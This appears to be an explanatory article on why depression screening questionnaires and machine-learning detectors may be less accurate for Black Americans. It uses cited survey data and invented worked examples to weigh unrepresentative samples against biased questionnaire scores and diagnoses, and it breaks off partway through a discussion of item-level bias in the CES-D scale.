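# Racial bias in depression screening tools built on unrepresentative samples: the case of Black Americans

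## Depression screening and depression among Black Americans

A depression screening tool is a quick test that identifies people who should have a fuller assessment, but it does not diagnose depression. The most familiar kind is a short questionnaire that a patient fills in at a clinic. A newer kind, the detector, is software that estimates depression from people's writing, speech, phone use or health records. A racially biased tool is less accurate for one racial group than for another. It may miss more of the depressed people in that group or flag more of the people who are well. Such bias is a concern for Black Americans because developers decide how a tool works by trying it on samples of people that often include few Black Americans.

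The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, recommends screening all adults and adolescents for depression (Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox, 2024, *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*). Because the tools are used on so many patients, even a small difference in accuracy affects a large number of people.

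### The PHQ-9

The questionnaire that matters most here is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. It asks how often, over the past two weeks, each of nine problems has bothered the person:

- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- feeling down, depressed or hopeless
- sleeping badly or too much
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- feeling like a failure
- trouble concentrating
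- moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
- thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm

Each of the nine problems scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" and 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. The usual cut-off is 10, and anyone who scores that or higher screens positive. Someone bothered by all nine problems on several days scores 9 and screens negative, while someone bothered by only five of them, but on more than half the days, scores 10 and screens positive.

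Two shorter versions of the PHQ-9 are widely used. The PHQ-8 omits the item on self-harm and is scored from 0 to 24. Scores of 10 to 14 count as moderate symptoms and 15 or more as severe. The PHQ-2 has only the first two questions.

*Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) used the cut-off of 10 and estimated that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over had depression in a given two weeks between August 2021 and August 2023. *Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression Among Adults* (Terlizzi and Zablotsky, 2024) found that only about 7.5% of adults scored 10 or above on the PHQ-8 in 2022. Both figures come from large surveys by the same federal statistics centre. Part of the difference is age, since the higher figure includes teenagers, who had the highest rate of any age group. Another part may be how the questions were asked. In the survey with the higher figure,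 people answered on a computer in private. In the other, an interviewer asked the questions, usually in the person's home, and Terlizzi and Zablotsky warn that interviewers may have influenced the answers. A percentage of people "with depression" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questionnaire, the cut-off and who asked the questions.

### Measures of accuracy

A screening tool can be accurate by one measure and poor by another. The results below are for a tool used on 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, with numbers made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

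| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20 are missed cases. Specificity is the share of people without depression whom the tool does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are depressed, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the people this tool flags are not depressed, because people without depression outnumber depressed people nine to one, and wrongly flagging 10% of them produces 90 false positives, compared with 80 correct flags.

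Positive predictive value depends on how common depression is in the group. Written out, it equals

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

In a group where only 50 people in 1,000 are depressed, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950, so its positive predictive value drops to 30%. This matters when comparing Black and White Americans, because a lower predictive value in one group may reflect only a lower rate of depression there, whereas lower sensitivity means the tool misses a larger share of depressed people.

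Many detectors give a risk instead of a yes or no. For these, calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, also matters. Suppose the tool in the table gives each flagged person a 47% chance of being depressed. That is correct for these 1,000 people but much too high for the group with 50 cases, where 30% of flagged people are depressed. In a second, related sense, developers calibrate a tool *on a sample* when they use that sample to set its weights and cut-offs.

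An overall figure can hide a poor result in a small group. If a tool catches 80% of depressed White people and 60% of depressed Black people, and Black people make up a tenth of the depressed people in the trial, its overall sensitivity is 78%. Detecting the lower figure requires a subgroup test, which measures the tool's accuracy separately in one named group, with enough cases to be informative.

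### Cut-offs, labels and samples

Developers choose a screening tool's cut-off score using a particular sample of people. They know each person's score and have used a more accurate method to determine who is depressed. They calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off, then choose the one that gives their preferred balance of missed cases and false alarms. A lower cut-off identifies more depressed people but also flags more people who are not depressed.

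Shaff and colleagues compared the PHQ-2 (scored from 0 to 6) with a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 in 1,012 American adults from different racial and ethnic groups, almost half of whom identified as Black or African American. A PHQ-2 cut-off of 2 had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 70%, compared with 73% and 96% at a cut-off of 3, and 55% and 99% at 4. A cut-off of 3 performed best overall, but the researchers suggested that 2 might be preferable because it would miss fewer cases. The choice between them depends on how serious one considers a missed case.

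The same study shows how much a sample can inflate a tool's apparent accuracy. At the cut-off of 3, the PHQ-2 had a positive predictive value of 92% in a sample where an unusually high share of participants, 40%, scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. If that share were 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 67%.

Researchers test a screening tool against a reference standard, the best available judgement of who is depressed, which usually comes from a structured clinical interview. Shaff and colleagues' comparison is also limited because they had no clinical interviews. They could measure how well two questions predict the answers to nine, but not how well either set finds depression, as they acknowledge. The problem is more acute for detectors, which developers train to predict a label, either a questionnaire score or a recorded diagnosis. A detector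 can match its label closely while reproducing its errors.

How researchers recruit a sample also matters. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so researchers can weight the results to represent the whole population. A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to reach, and their chances of selection are unknown. Shaff and colleagues, for example, used paid members of online market-research panels. In snowball sampling, participants recruit people they know, who then recruit others. Because people mostly know people like themselves, the sample can come to resemble the first participants.

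Probability samples can also be unrepresentative, because some of the people selected do not take part. In the 2022 survey that Terlizzi and Zablotsky used, the final response rate for adults was 47.7%. National household surveys like this one also leave out people in prisons and other institutions. This exclusion matters more for Black Americans because the United States imprisons them at a higher rate than White Americans.

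### The National Survey of American Life

By most survey measures, Black Americans have depression less often than White Americans, but their depression is more likely to persist and less likely to be treated. The main source for this pattern is the National Survey of American Life, a probability sample of households interviewed between February 2001 and June 2003. Williams, Gonzalez, Neighbors and colleagues (2007), in *Prevalence and Distribution of Major Depressive Disorder in African Americans, Caribbean Blacks*, analysed data from 3,570 African Americans, 1,621 Caribbean Blacks and 891 non-Hispanic White adults.

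The survey's interviewers, who were trained but were not clinicians, used the Composite International Diagnostic Interview rather than a screening questionnaire. This interview is a fixed series of questions that leads to a diagnosis of major depressive disorder (clinical depression) under the psychiatric manual then in force. *Social Determinants of Depression* (Assari, 2017) reports that studies in which clinicians reassessed people without knowing the interview's result found good agreement, particularly for depression. The survey's response rate was about 70% among both African Americans and White adults.

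Separating African Americans from Caribbean Blacks is unusual and valuable. Most surveys group both under "Black", so the average mostly reflects the much larger African American population. Assari, who excluded Caribbean Blacks from his own analysis, describes them as a distinct group with higher social and economic status, more recent immigration and no history of slavery in the United States.

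Williams and colleagues supply the lifetime and persistence figures below; the news service HealthDay reported those for the past 12 months.

| | Depression at some point in life | Depression in past 12 months | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 10.4% | 5.9% | 56.5% |
| Caribbean Blacks | 12.9% | 7.2% | 56.0% |
| White Americans | 17.9% | 6.9% | 38.6% |

Persistence here is the share of people with depression at some point in their lives who also had it in the past year. It is the second column divided by the first, which for African Americans is 5.9 divided by 10.4. The survey asked people once rather than following them over time, so the persistence figure depends on how well they remembered and reported old episodes. If one group forgot or failed to report more of its past depression, its lifetime figure would fall and its persistence would rise, even if the illness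 itself were no different.

The large gap is in lifetime depression. Williams and colleagues judged past-year rates to be similar among African Americans, Caribbean Blacks and White adults, with Caribbean Blacks having the highest rate. Using the same survey, Assari found a lower risk of a past-year depressive episode among African Americans than among White adults, in a model that adjusted for income, gender, age and region. Screening tools are meant to detect current depression, so past-year figures are more relevant to them than lifetime ones, and the past-year difference is small enough to depend on the method of analysis.

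African Americans and Caribbean Blacks had a lower lifetime prevalence of depression than White respondents, but both groups were more likely to rate their depression as severe or very severe, and as more disabling. Among those who met the criteria for depression, 45.0% of African Americans and 24.3% of Caribbean Blacks had received any form of therapy for it. In a summary of the study, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) compared these figures with a rate of 57% for adults in earlier research. NIMH also noted that in severe cases the treatment rate was slightly higher among African Americans but fell to 21.9% among Caribbean Blacks. An average over all Black respondents would have hidden this difference between the two groups.

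According to *Ethnic Variation in the Cross-sectional Association between Domains of Depressive Symptoms*, the survey drew its White respondents from the same areas as its Black respondents, in proportion to them. This makes the comparison between neighbours fairer, but it limits the comparison with White Americans in general, because White people in places where few Black people live had little chance of being included.

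Older surveys also found equal or lower rates of depression among Black Americans on average, but higher rates among Black women of certain ages. *Lifetime and Twelve-Month Prevalence, Persistence, and Unmet Treatment Needs*, a study of Black women in the same survey, reports that a large 1980s study found African Americans equally or less likely than White Americans to have major depression, but Black women aged 18 to 24 more likely to have it than White women of that age. A national survey in the 1990s found lower rates among Black women than White women overall, but a higher rate among Black women aged 35 to 44.

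In *Are Distressed Black Women Also Depressed?*, Robinson, Erving and Thomas Tobin (2022) describe a recurring research finding that Black Americans have lower rates of diagnosed disorder than White Americans but similar or higher levels of distress on symptom questionnaires. They used data from 328 Black women in Nashville who completed both a 20-item symptom scale and a diagnostic interview between 2011 and 2014. The women's average score on the scale was 16.02, just above the threshold of 16 for clinical significance. On the interview, about 75% had never had major depression and 12% had had it in the past year. Some gap is to be expected because the two instruments cover different periods and do not measure the same thing. Even so, anyone adjusting a screening tool for these women has to decide which of the two to rely on.

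### Newer figures on prevalence and treatment

Recent federal surveys do not publish separate figures for African Americans and Caribbean Blacks, and their prevalence findings depend on what they measure. PHQ-8 results show no sign of a lower rate among Black adults than among White adults. Terlizzi and Zablotsky found that in 2022, 5.4% of Black adults had moderate symptoms and 2.7% had severe symptoms, compared with 4.7% and 3.1% of White adults. About 8% of each group therefore scored at or above the cut-off of 10.

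The result is different for "any mental illness", a broader category that includes disorders besides depression. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) estimates its prevalence through the annual National Survey on Drug Use and Health. On average over 2022 to 2024, 20.0% of Black adults had a mental illness in the past year, compared with 24.6% of White adults, according to SAMHSA's *Any Mental Illness or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025). For 2025, Black Health's *Mental Health Treatment for Black Adults*, which transcribes the agency's latest tables, gives 17.2% for Black adults and 20.6% for all adults.

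SAMHSA changed its method between the 20.0% and 17.2% estimates, so the drop should not be read as an improvement. Its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* describes how the survey estimates mental illness without diagnosing its respondents. In 2023 and 2024, clinicians interviewed a sample of the adult respondents by telephone or video. Statisticians used those interviews to fit a model that predicts how likely a person is to have a mental illness, then applied it to every adult in the surveys from 2021 to 2025. The national figure therefore comes from something very like a screening tool, calibrated on a sample. If the model fits Black respondents less well than others, the prevalence estimate for Black adults will also be inaccurate.

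Self-reported diagnoses show yet another pattern. In *Lifetime Rates Of Depression In Black And Hispanic Communities Surpass Whites, Others*, Brown reported a Gallup poll in which the share of Black and of Hispanic adults who said they had ever been diagnosed with depression had overtaken the share of White adults, which had long been slightly higher. A rise in reported diagnoses could mean more depression, more contact with doctors or more willingness to tell a pollster.

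The evidence on treatment is more consistent. The federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) tracks the share of adults with a major depressive episode who received treatment within the year. In 2023 it was 63.5% for Black adults (95% confidence interval 56.9 to 69.7) and 74.6% for White adults (72.4 to 76.8); both groups exclude Hispanic people. In 2021 the figures were 49.6% and 64.0%. Treatment became more common in both groups, and the gap went from about 14 percentage points to 11, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error. The country as a whole has passed the official target of 65.6%, but Black adults had not reached it in 2023.

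A similar gap of about 13 percentage points existed in 2006. That year, 60.1% of Black adults and 73.3% of White adults with a major depressive episode received treatment, according to *Adults with a major depressive episode in the last 12 months*, a table from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, another federal body. Surveys have changed since then, so these figures cannot be used to tell whether treatment rates have improved for either group.

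The 2025 figures, which cover all mental illness, show the same ordering. In Black Health's transcription, 40.5% of Black adults with a mental illness received treatment, compared with 50.9% of all adults with one. The measure is broad, counting inpatient and outpatient care, medication, telehealth and treatment in jail. Among Black adults with serious mental illness, 58.8% received at least one of these. SAMHSA reworded its treatment questions in June 2024, so these figures do not continue the earlier series.

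Black Health concludes that the gap is in access to care, not in the prevalence of mental illness. The treatment figures are hard to dispute, but the conclusion about prevalence assumes that the survey detects mental illness equally well in Black adults and in everyone else. If it misses depression in some Black adults, it counts them neither as ill nor as untreated, and the real shortfall in care could be larger than the published one.

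There is disagreement about what this means for screening tools. Some blame the samples, arguing that developers tuned their tools on too few Black Americans, often recruited in ways that skewed who took part, and should recruit better. Others blame the questionnaires and diagnoses used as labels, and say that adding more Black participants would not correct this error. Those who put treatment first argue that finding more cases does little good while so many Black Americans with known depression go without care. Others would release the tools and check their accuracy in use, because a delay also leaves people with depression unidentified.

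## The case that skewed samples are the cause

Those who blame the samples argue that a detector learns to recognise depression in the kind of people its developers recruited, and misses it more often in everyone else. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) made this case in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, using two collections of Twitter posts that researchers commonly train detectors on.

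Researchers can skew a sample without intending to, as the way they assembled these collections shows. To build the smaller one, CLPsych, they searched public tweets from 2008 to 2013 for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with depression", then read the matches and discarded any that were not genuine. After dropping people with fewer than 100 tweets, Aguirre and his co-authors had 475 users with depression and 475 controls of similar estimated age and gender. The original researchers had not matched the controls on race. The larger collection, MULTITASK, combines part of CLPsych with data gathered in the same way and has 1,400 users with depression and 1,400 controls. Such a search finds only people who have a diagnosis and are willing to announce it in public. That willingness depends partly on how the people around them regard mental illness, so it may differ between racial groups.

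Nobody knows how common depression is among Twitter users of each race. Aguirre and colleagues therefore estimated what a representative collection would look like by combining the racial make-up of American Twitter users with depression rates from two national surveys. One survey found no significant racial difference, and the other found depression 1.25 times as common among White Americans. White users were over-represented in both CLPsych and MULTITASK, and Black users were under-represented in MULTITASK. Hispanic users were the most under-represented, and the training portion of CLPsych contained no Hispanic men. These counts are approximate because each user's race was inferred by software from their wording, with about 82% accuracy in its developers' tests.

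Detectors trained on these collections were generally less accurate for people of colour, and Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the best remedy is to build new collections that represent the population better. They also note that most collections do not record race, so nobody can check how a new method performs in each group. But they do not attribute the whole problem to the samples, since a gap remained even when they trained detectors on equal numbers from each group. Their evidence suggests that skewed samples are one cause but may not be the only one.

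### Snowball sampling

Snowball sampling, in which participants recruit one another, can skew a sample even more directly than a keyword search. The first participants, called seeds, are usually people who are easy to find, such as the patients of one clinic or the members of one email list. The people they invite form the first wave, the first wave invites the second, and so on until the sample is large enough.

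Respondent-driven sampling is attractive because it needs no list of the population, called a sampling frame. This is also its main weakness because, as *Probability based estimation theory for respondent driven sampling* explains, the data then depend on things outside the researcher's control, including the social network through which invitations travel. Homophily, people's tendency to know others like themselves, affects who receives an invitation.

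An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that White participants invite a Black person 5% of the time, and Black participants do so 80% of the time. If *b* is the Black share of one wave, the Black share of the next is

0.05 × (1 − *b*) + 0.80 × *b* = 0.05 + 0.75*b*.

The table applies this formula to a study with no Black seeds and to one in which every seed is Black.

| | No Black seeds | All seeds Black |
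|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0% | 100% |
| Wave 1 | 5% | 80% |
| Wave 2 | 8.75% | 65% |
| Wave 3 | 11.6% | 53.8% |
| Wave 10 | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| Eventual share | 20% | 20% |

Both columns approach 20%, the value at which *b* equals 0.05 + 0.75*b*. This limit depends only on the two invitation rates, not on the Black share of the population.

Most studies stop long before they reach such a limit, and participants from the early waves remain in the sample. If the study without Black seeds starts with 10 people and each participant invites two more, it has 150 participants after three waves. About 14 of them, or 9%, are Black.

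Researchers also do not know anyone's chance of selection, so they cannot weight an ordinary snowball sample as they would a probability sample. Someone who knows many people in the network could be invited by any of them, while someone who knows none of the participants cannot be invited.

### Respondent-driven sampling

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 to reduce these biases, and tried it on 277 people in Connecticut who injected drugs. Each participant receives a few numbered coupons to give to others in the group under study. Researchers pay participants for taking part and for each person who arrives with one of their coupons. Limiting the coupons prevents a few well-connected people from recruiting most of the sample. Researchers use the coupon numbers to track who recruited whom, and participants also report how many members of the group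 they know.

The method corrects for the choice of seeds by letting the chains grow long. Heckathorn proved that, under his assumptions, the sample's final make-up does not depend on the seeds, just as both columns in the table approach 20%.

A second correction is needed because people with more contacts are more likely to receive a coupon. In the example, if every acquaintance is mutual and Black and White people have equally many contacts, the population is also 20% Black and the eventual sample is accurate. If White people instead have 20 contacts on average and Black people have 10, the same invitation rates imply that the population is one-third Black, although the sample still tends to 20%. Researchers correct for this by weighting each participant by one divided by their number of contacts. The Black participants then contribute 0.20 ÷ 10 = 0.02 and the White participants 0.80 ÷ 20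 = 0.04, so the weighted Black share is one-third, which matches the population.

The correction works only if the chains are long enough. After three waves with no Black seeds, the third wave is 11.6% Black, and the same weighting gives an estimate of 21% instead of 33%. The correction also assumes that people count their contacts accurately and choose among them at random. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009), a critical assessment of the method, warns that its good statistical properties depend heavily on assumptions that are often unrealistic, and calls for more data on how participants behave.

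The same paper notes that the formulas treat recruitment as though one person could enter the sample repeatedly, when in practice each person takes part once. The resulting error can be substantial when the sample includes a large fraction of the population, so it could matter in a study of one clinic's Black patients but would hardly matter in a study of Black Americans as a whole.

Even when the assumptions hold, the correction only changes how much each participant counts. A developer with 14 Black participants still has only those 14 people to learn from about how depression appears in Black Americans.

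### Surveys that spread through Black women's networks

Snowball sampling also reaches Black participants if the seeds are Black, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Two surveys that recruited Black women this way show how well it works and which women it tends to miss.

McCall, Schwartz and Khairat (2020), in *The Acceptability of Text Messaging to Help African American Women Manage Anxiety*, surveyed 101 women in the summer of 2018. They sent the survey link through direct emails, mailing lists and social media, and encouraged respondents to share it with family, friends and professional organisations. Of the women surveyed, 85% had at least a bachelor's degree and 61% had a graduate degree.

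McCall, Foster and Schwartz (2023) used a similar method in *Attitudes Toward Seeking Mental Health Services and Mobile Technology* to reach 395 Black women between October 2019 and January 2020. Their mailing lists included those of the National Council of Negro Women, university student groups and churches. Of these women, 79% had at least a bachelor's degree, 94% had health insurance, and only 13 had no education beyond high school. McCall, Foster and colleagues (2023) reported the same women's anxiety results in *Black American women's attitudes toward seeking mental health services*, and compared the 79% who had at least a bachelor's degree with 28% of Black women in general.

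The survey's size could not prevent this. The researchers calculated that they needed 385 respondents to estimate a percentage to within 5 points. That margin covers chance variation in a random sample but not the effects of who receives the link, and the survey differed from the population by 51 points on education.

The women also completed the PHQ-9. Across all age groups, about 20% scored 10 or more, compared with about 8% of Black adults on the PHQ-8 in the 2022 federal survey. The comparison is rough because the federal survey included men and had interviewers ask the questions. Still, women who had experienced depression may have been more likely to open a survey about mental health, and 30% of the respondents said they had been diagnosed with depression.

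McCall and her co-authors studied attitudes to receiving mental health care by phone, and they acknowledged the limits of their recruitment. They did not use the answers to tune a screening tool. A developer who recruited this way would solve the shortage of Black participants but would learn little about Black women without degrees or insurance, and would have no men in the sample.

### How developers of detectors find participants

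Developers of tools that detect mental illness from social media posts rarely use probability samples. Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, reviewed 47 studies published after 2010. Most used Twitter, and over 90% relied on English-language posts.

The reviewers estimate that around 80% of the studies used non-probability sampling. The figure covers convenience samples and keyword filtering, in which researchers collect posts containing terms such as "depression" or "#MentalHealth". The reviewers do not mention snowball sampling, in which participants recruit one another. The figure is therefore evidence that studies in this field often don't know each person's chance of being selected, but not evidence of how often snowball sampling is the reason.

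The other 20% or so also had the problem, since none of the 47 studies had a fully representative sample of social media users or posts. Larger samples were not necessarily representative either. One study analysed 4,124 Facebook posts from 43 undergraduates. Another analysed more than 56 million tweets from 70,000 users in seven large American cities, but it still left out people in small towns and people who do not use Twitter.

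Keyword filtering can exclude people with unrecognised depression, whom a screening tool is meant to find. Someone who writes about exhaustion and sleepless nights but never uses the word "depression" may not enter the sample. If Black users with depression use the clinical term less often than White users with depression, the filter removes a larger share of them before training starts. Cao and colleagues suggest combining keyword searches with random sampling, which would bring in some of the people keywords miss.

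The review is weaker evidence about race. It describes biases of platform, keyword selection, language, geography and self-selection, but does not treat race as a separate category. Many of the studies did not report detailed demographics, so readers cannot tell how many Black people they included. Evidence that the samples contained too few Black people has to come from studies such as that of Aguirre and colleagues, who estimated race themselves.

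Cao and colleagues also consider these limitations largely unavoidable, given how social media platforms work and how researchers can collect data from them. This makes the problem hard to fix simply by recruiting better. Developers working from public posts have no equivalent of a clinic's patient list from which to draw a random sample, and the people who post are self-selected.

### From a skewed sample to missed cases

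A skewed sample can affect a detector at each stage of its development. In training, software adjusts the weights it gives to different signs of depression to reduce total error across the sample. Suppose the sample has 950 White and 50 Black participants, and a change in the weights lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point among White participants but raises it by 10 points among Black participants. The change removes about 9.5 errors and adds 5. Total errors fall by 4.5, so training favours the change even though it makes the tool much worse for Black people.

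The choice of cut-off can add to the problem. Suppose a detector gives scores from 0 to 100, and its developers choose a cut-off of 50 because it works well for the sample as a whole. Depressed White people score 60.4 on average and depressed Black people 51.3, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The detector would then catch 85% of the depressed White people and 55% of the depressed Black people.

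Lowering the cut-off to 41 for Black people would raise sensitivity from 55% to 85%. But if Black people without depression score 35 on average, with the same spread, it would also reduce specificity from 93% to 73%, roughly quadrupling the number of false alarms. No cut-off can make the detector better at telling depressed Black people from those who are well; that would require different weights or different signs.

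An overall sensitivity figure would not show this gap. If the developers test the detector on 180 depressed White people and 20 depressed Black people, it catches 153 of the White people and 11 of the Black people, for an overall sensitivity of 82%. If it missed all 20 Black people, its overall sensitivity would still be 76.5%.

Publishing the figure for Black participants separately would reveal the gap, but with only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 55% runs from about 34% to 74%. The shortage of Black participants made the tool less accurate, and it also makes the loss of accuracy harder to measure.

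This account shows how a skewed sample could cause missed cases, but not that it always does. If depression produced the same signs in Black and White people, weights learned from White participants would work equally well for Black patients, and the composition of the sample would matter much less. The argument that skewed samples cause missed cases therefore depends on some relevant difference between the people in the sample and the people the tool will screen.

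### What reweighting can repair

One such difference is in the mix of people. The sample might contain too many graduates or too few older people, while the relationship between the signs and depression is the same for everyone with given characteristics. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and they can correct it by giving each participant the weight

p_target(*x*) ÷ p_sample(*x*).

Here *x* is a person's measured characteristics, including the signs that the tool uses. The top of the fraction is how common those characteristics are in the population to be screened, and the bottom is how common they are in the sample. The scarcer a person's characteristics are in the sample relative to that population, the more that person counts.

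The survey of 395 Black women can illustrate weighting, using education alone. Graduates were 79% of the sample but, on the researchers' comparison figure, 28% of Black women. Each graduate would get a weight of 0.28 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.35, and each of the others 0.72 ÷ 0.21, or about 3.4. The weighted sample would then have the right educational mix, but the results would be less precise because they would depend heavily on the 83 women without degrees. By a standard approximation, the weighted sample would be only about as informative as a random sample of 154 people.

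Such weighting can correct only for measured characteristics. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* makes this point about estimating how common diabetes is. Researchers can weight each subgroup's rate by its size, but they often cannot observe the subgroups that matter, so their estimate may be badly wrong. In the survey of Black women, the 83 without degrees had mostly received the link through the same organisations and friends as everyone else, or seen it on social media. They may differ from other Black women without degrees in ways that the survey did not record.

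Weighting also cannot correct for a group that is entirely absent from the sample. The CLPsych training set had no Hispanic men, so the denominator of their weight is zero and the weight is undefined. A snowball sample that never reaches a Black participant has the same problem.

The problem is harder when the signs relate to depression differently in each group. A hypothetical detector might use a single sign, such as frequent use of the word "I", that is equally common among Black and White people. The sign helps identify depression among White people, but among Black people the depression rate is 12% with or without the sign. The sample is 5% Black and the population to be screened is 20% Black, so the developer gives each Black participant a weight of 4 and each White participant a weight of about 0.84.

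| | True risk, White people | True risk, Black people | Estimate without weights | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 30% | 12% | 29.1% | 26.4% |
| Sign absent | 5% | 12% | 5.4% | 6.4% |

The weighted estimates are correct averages for the whole population but badly wrong for Black people. A depressed Black person without the sign gets a risk estimate of 6.4%, about half the true figure. Adding more Black participants in the same proportions would not help either if the detector applies one rule to everyone. The developer would need to fit a separate relationship for Black people or find signs that work in both groups.

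There is some evidence that skewed samples contribute to the bias. In the CLPsych data, depressed users in general used first-person pronouns more than controls, but Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour. They also narrowed the gap in accuracy by balancing the racial mix of the training data, which suggests that the mix contributed to the gap, though overall performance fell somewhat.

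If signs of depression relate to the condition differently in Black Americans, developers need data from enough Black participants to estimate that relationship reliably. They cannot rely on weighting a small number of Black participants more heavily. They also need accurate labels, since a sign may appear useless in a group only because the labels misidentify who in that group is depressed.

### Whether a sample needs to be representative

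The epidemiologists Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argue in *Why representativeness should be avoided* that a representative sample may be essential for opinion polls and public-health applications but is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study. They point out that immunologists who experiment on hamsters deliberately choose very unrepresentative ones.

The argument for narrow samples works best for questions about causes. A researcher who wants to know whether depression can slow people's speech may learn more from a group of similar people, because fewer other differences could explain the result. The finding might apply widely even if every participant came from one university. A screening tool may begin with such research, which suggests signs worth measuring.

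A screening tool needs numbers, such as the weight of each sign, the cut-off and the predicted risk, and these can change from one population to another. In *Is representativeness the right question?*, Schooling and Jones (2014) agree that experiments do not need representative samples to test scientific models, but they consider representative studies "immensely valuable" for building models that sort people by risk. Their example is SCORE, which predicts deaths from heart disease in Europe. It uses the same risk factors everywhere but has different models for high-risk and low-risk countries, and a country may move between the two categories over time.

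A depression screening tool is much closer to a risk model like SCORE than to an experiment on hamsters. Rothman and colleagues themselves make an exception for public-health applications, and screening is one. Schooling and Jones add that representativeness is specific to a time and place, so risk models need regular updates. Even a perfectly representative sample of Twitter users from 2008 to 2013 would be a doubtful basis for a tool used today.

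The objection is still useful to developers, because a sample that matches the national population is a poor way to study a minority. Of 1,000 American adults chosen at random, about 130 would be Black, and at the rate in the 2022 federal survey only about 10 of those would score above the PHQ-8 cut-off. Recruiting far more Black participants than their share of the population is more efficient, even though it makes the whole sample less representative. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* describes a related argument from Rothman and colleagues, that studying several unrepresentative samples can reveal an effect that a single pooled sample would hide.

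Developers who oversample Black people still need to be careful about which Black people they recruit. If they enrolled 500 Black women through college alumni mailing lists, they would have little evidence about how the tool works for the 72% of Black women without a bachelor's degree.

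## The case that questionnaires and diagnoses are the cause

A developer could recruit Black Americans of every age, income and region and still build a biased detector, because a detector learns to reproduce the questionnaire scores or diagnoses it is trained on. If a questionnaire gives Black patients lower scores than equally depressed White patients, a detector trained on those scores will underestimate depression in Black patients. Adding Black participants would only make the detector reproduce this error more precisely, because their scores would have the same bias.

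A questionnaire score can mislead if groups understand or answer the questions differently. A recorded diagnosis also depends on whether the person saw a doctor and what the doctor decided. Researchers have found little racial bias in individual PHQ-9 items. Diagnoses are the more doubtful label, although much of the evidence against them is indirect.

### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with equally severe depression get the same expected score whatever their group. Nobody can observe severity directly, so researchers infer it from the pattern of answers, using a method called factor analysis. For each item, such as tiredness, they assume an underlying response:

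response = loading × severity + error.

The loading measures how closely the item follows depression. The person's answer is "several days" if the response passes only the first threshold, "more than half the days" if it also passes the second, and "nearly every day" if it passes all three.

Loadings can differ between groups. Shaff and colleagues found that the loading of the PHQ-9's self-harm item was 0.90 in the youngest generation but 0.36 among baby boomers, whose answers to that item were only weakly related to their other symptoms.

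The threshold for choosing an answer can also differ between groups. Suppose that among Black and White people with the same severity of depression, underlying tiredness follows the same bell curve. If the threshold for "more than half the days" is half a standard deviation above the average for White people and one standard deviation above it for Black people, 31% of the White people and 16% of the Black people will choose that answer or a higher one. A Black patient who loses one point in this way on each of two items could score 9 instead of 11 and screen negative.

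Researchers test for invariance by fitting a model to several groups at once and requiring more of it to be equal across groups at each step. *Measurement Invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) Depression Screener* (Patel, 2017) used data on 24,014 adults, about 5,700 of them Black, from a federal health survey that uses probability sampling. Patel grouped the items into two factors, one for sleep, tiredness and appetite and the other for the remaining six symptoms. Patel first confirmed that the two factors suited each racial group separately, then imposed the constraints below. The comparative fit index measures how well the model matches the data, with 1 as a perfect match. A drop of 0.010 or more from one step to the next would have counted as a failure.

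| Step | What must be equal across groups | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | 0.989 |
| Weak, or metric | Loadings as well | 0.991 |
| Strong, or scalar | Thresholds as well | 0.989 |
| Strict | Size of the errors as well | 0.991 |

The index never fell by more than 0.002. Patel concluded that researchers can compare PHQ-9 scores across these groups, and that the questionnaire is unlikely to miss more depression in one group than in another. But Patel acknowledged that the index might not be sensitive enough to detect a meaningful difference. It summarises nine items and four racial and ethnic groups in one number, so a problem with a single item could go unnoticed.

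### Checking one item at a time

A more detailed check is to match people from different groups on overall severity and compare their answers to each item. When the matched people answer an item differently, researchers call this differential item functioning.

The clearest example comes from an older questionnaire, the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression scale (CES-D), which is the scale from the Nashville study of Black women. It has 20 items, each worth up to 3 points. *Test of item-response bias in the CES-D scale* (Cole, 2000) analysed answers from 2,340 older people in New Haven. Among people with the same overall level of symptoms, the odds of giving a higher answer to "people are unfriendly" were 2.29 times as high for Black respondents as for White ones (95% confidence interval 1.74 to 3.02). For "people dislike me", they were 2.96 times as high (2.15 to 4.07). If 10% of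 White respondents with a given level of symptoms said that people disliked them, the second ratio would imply that about 25% of Black respondents with the same level did.

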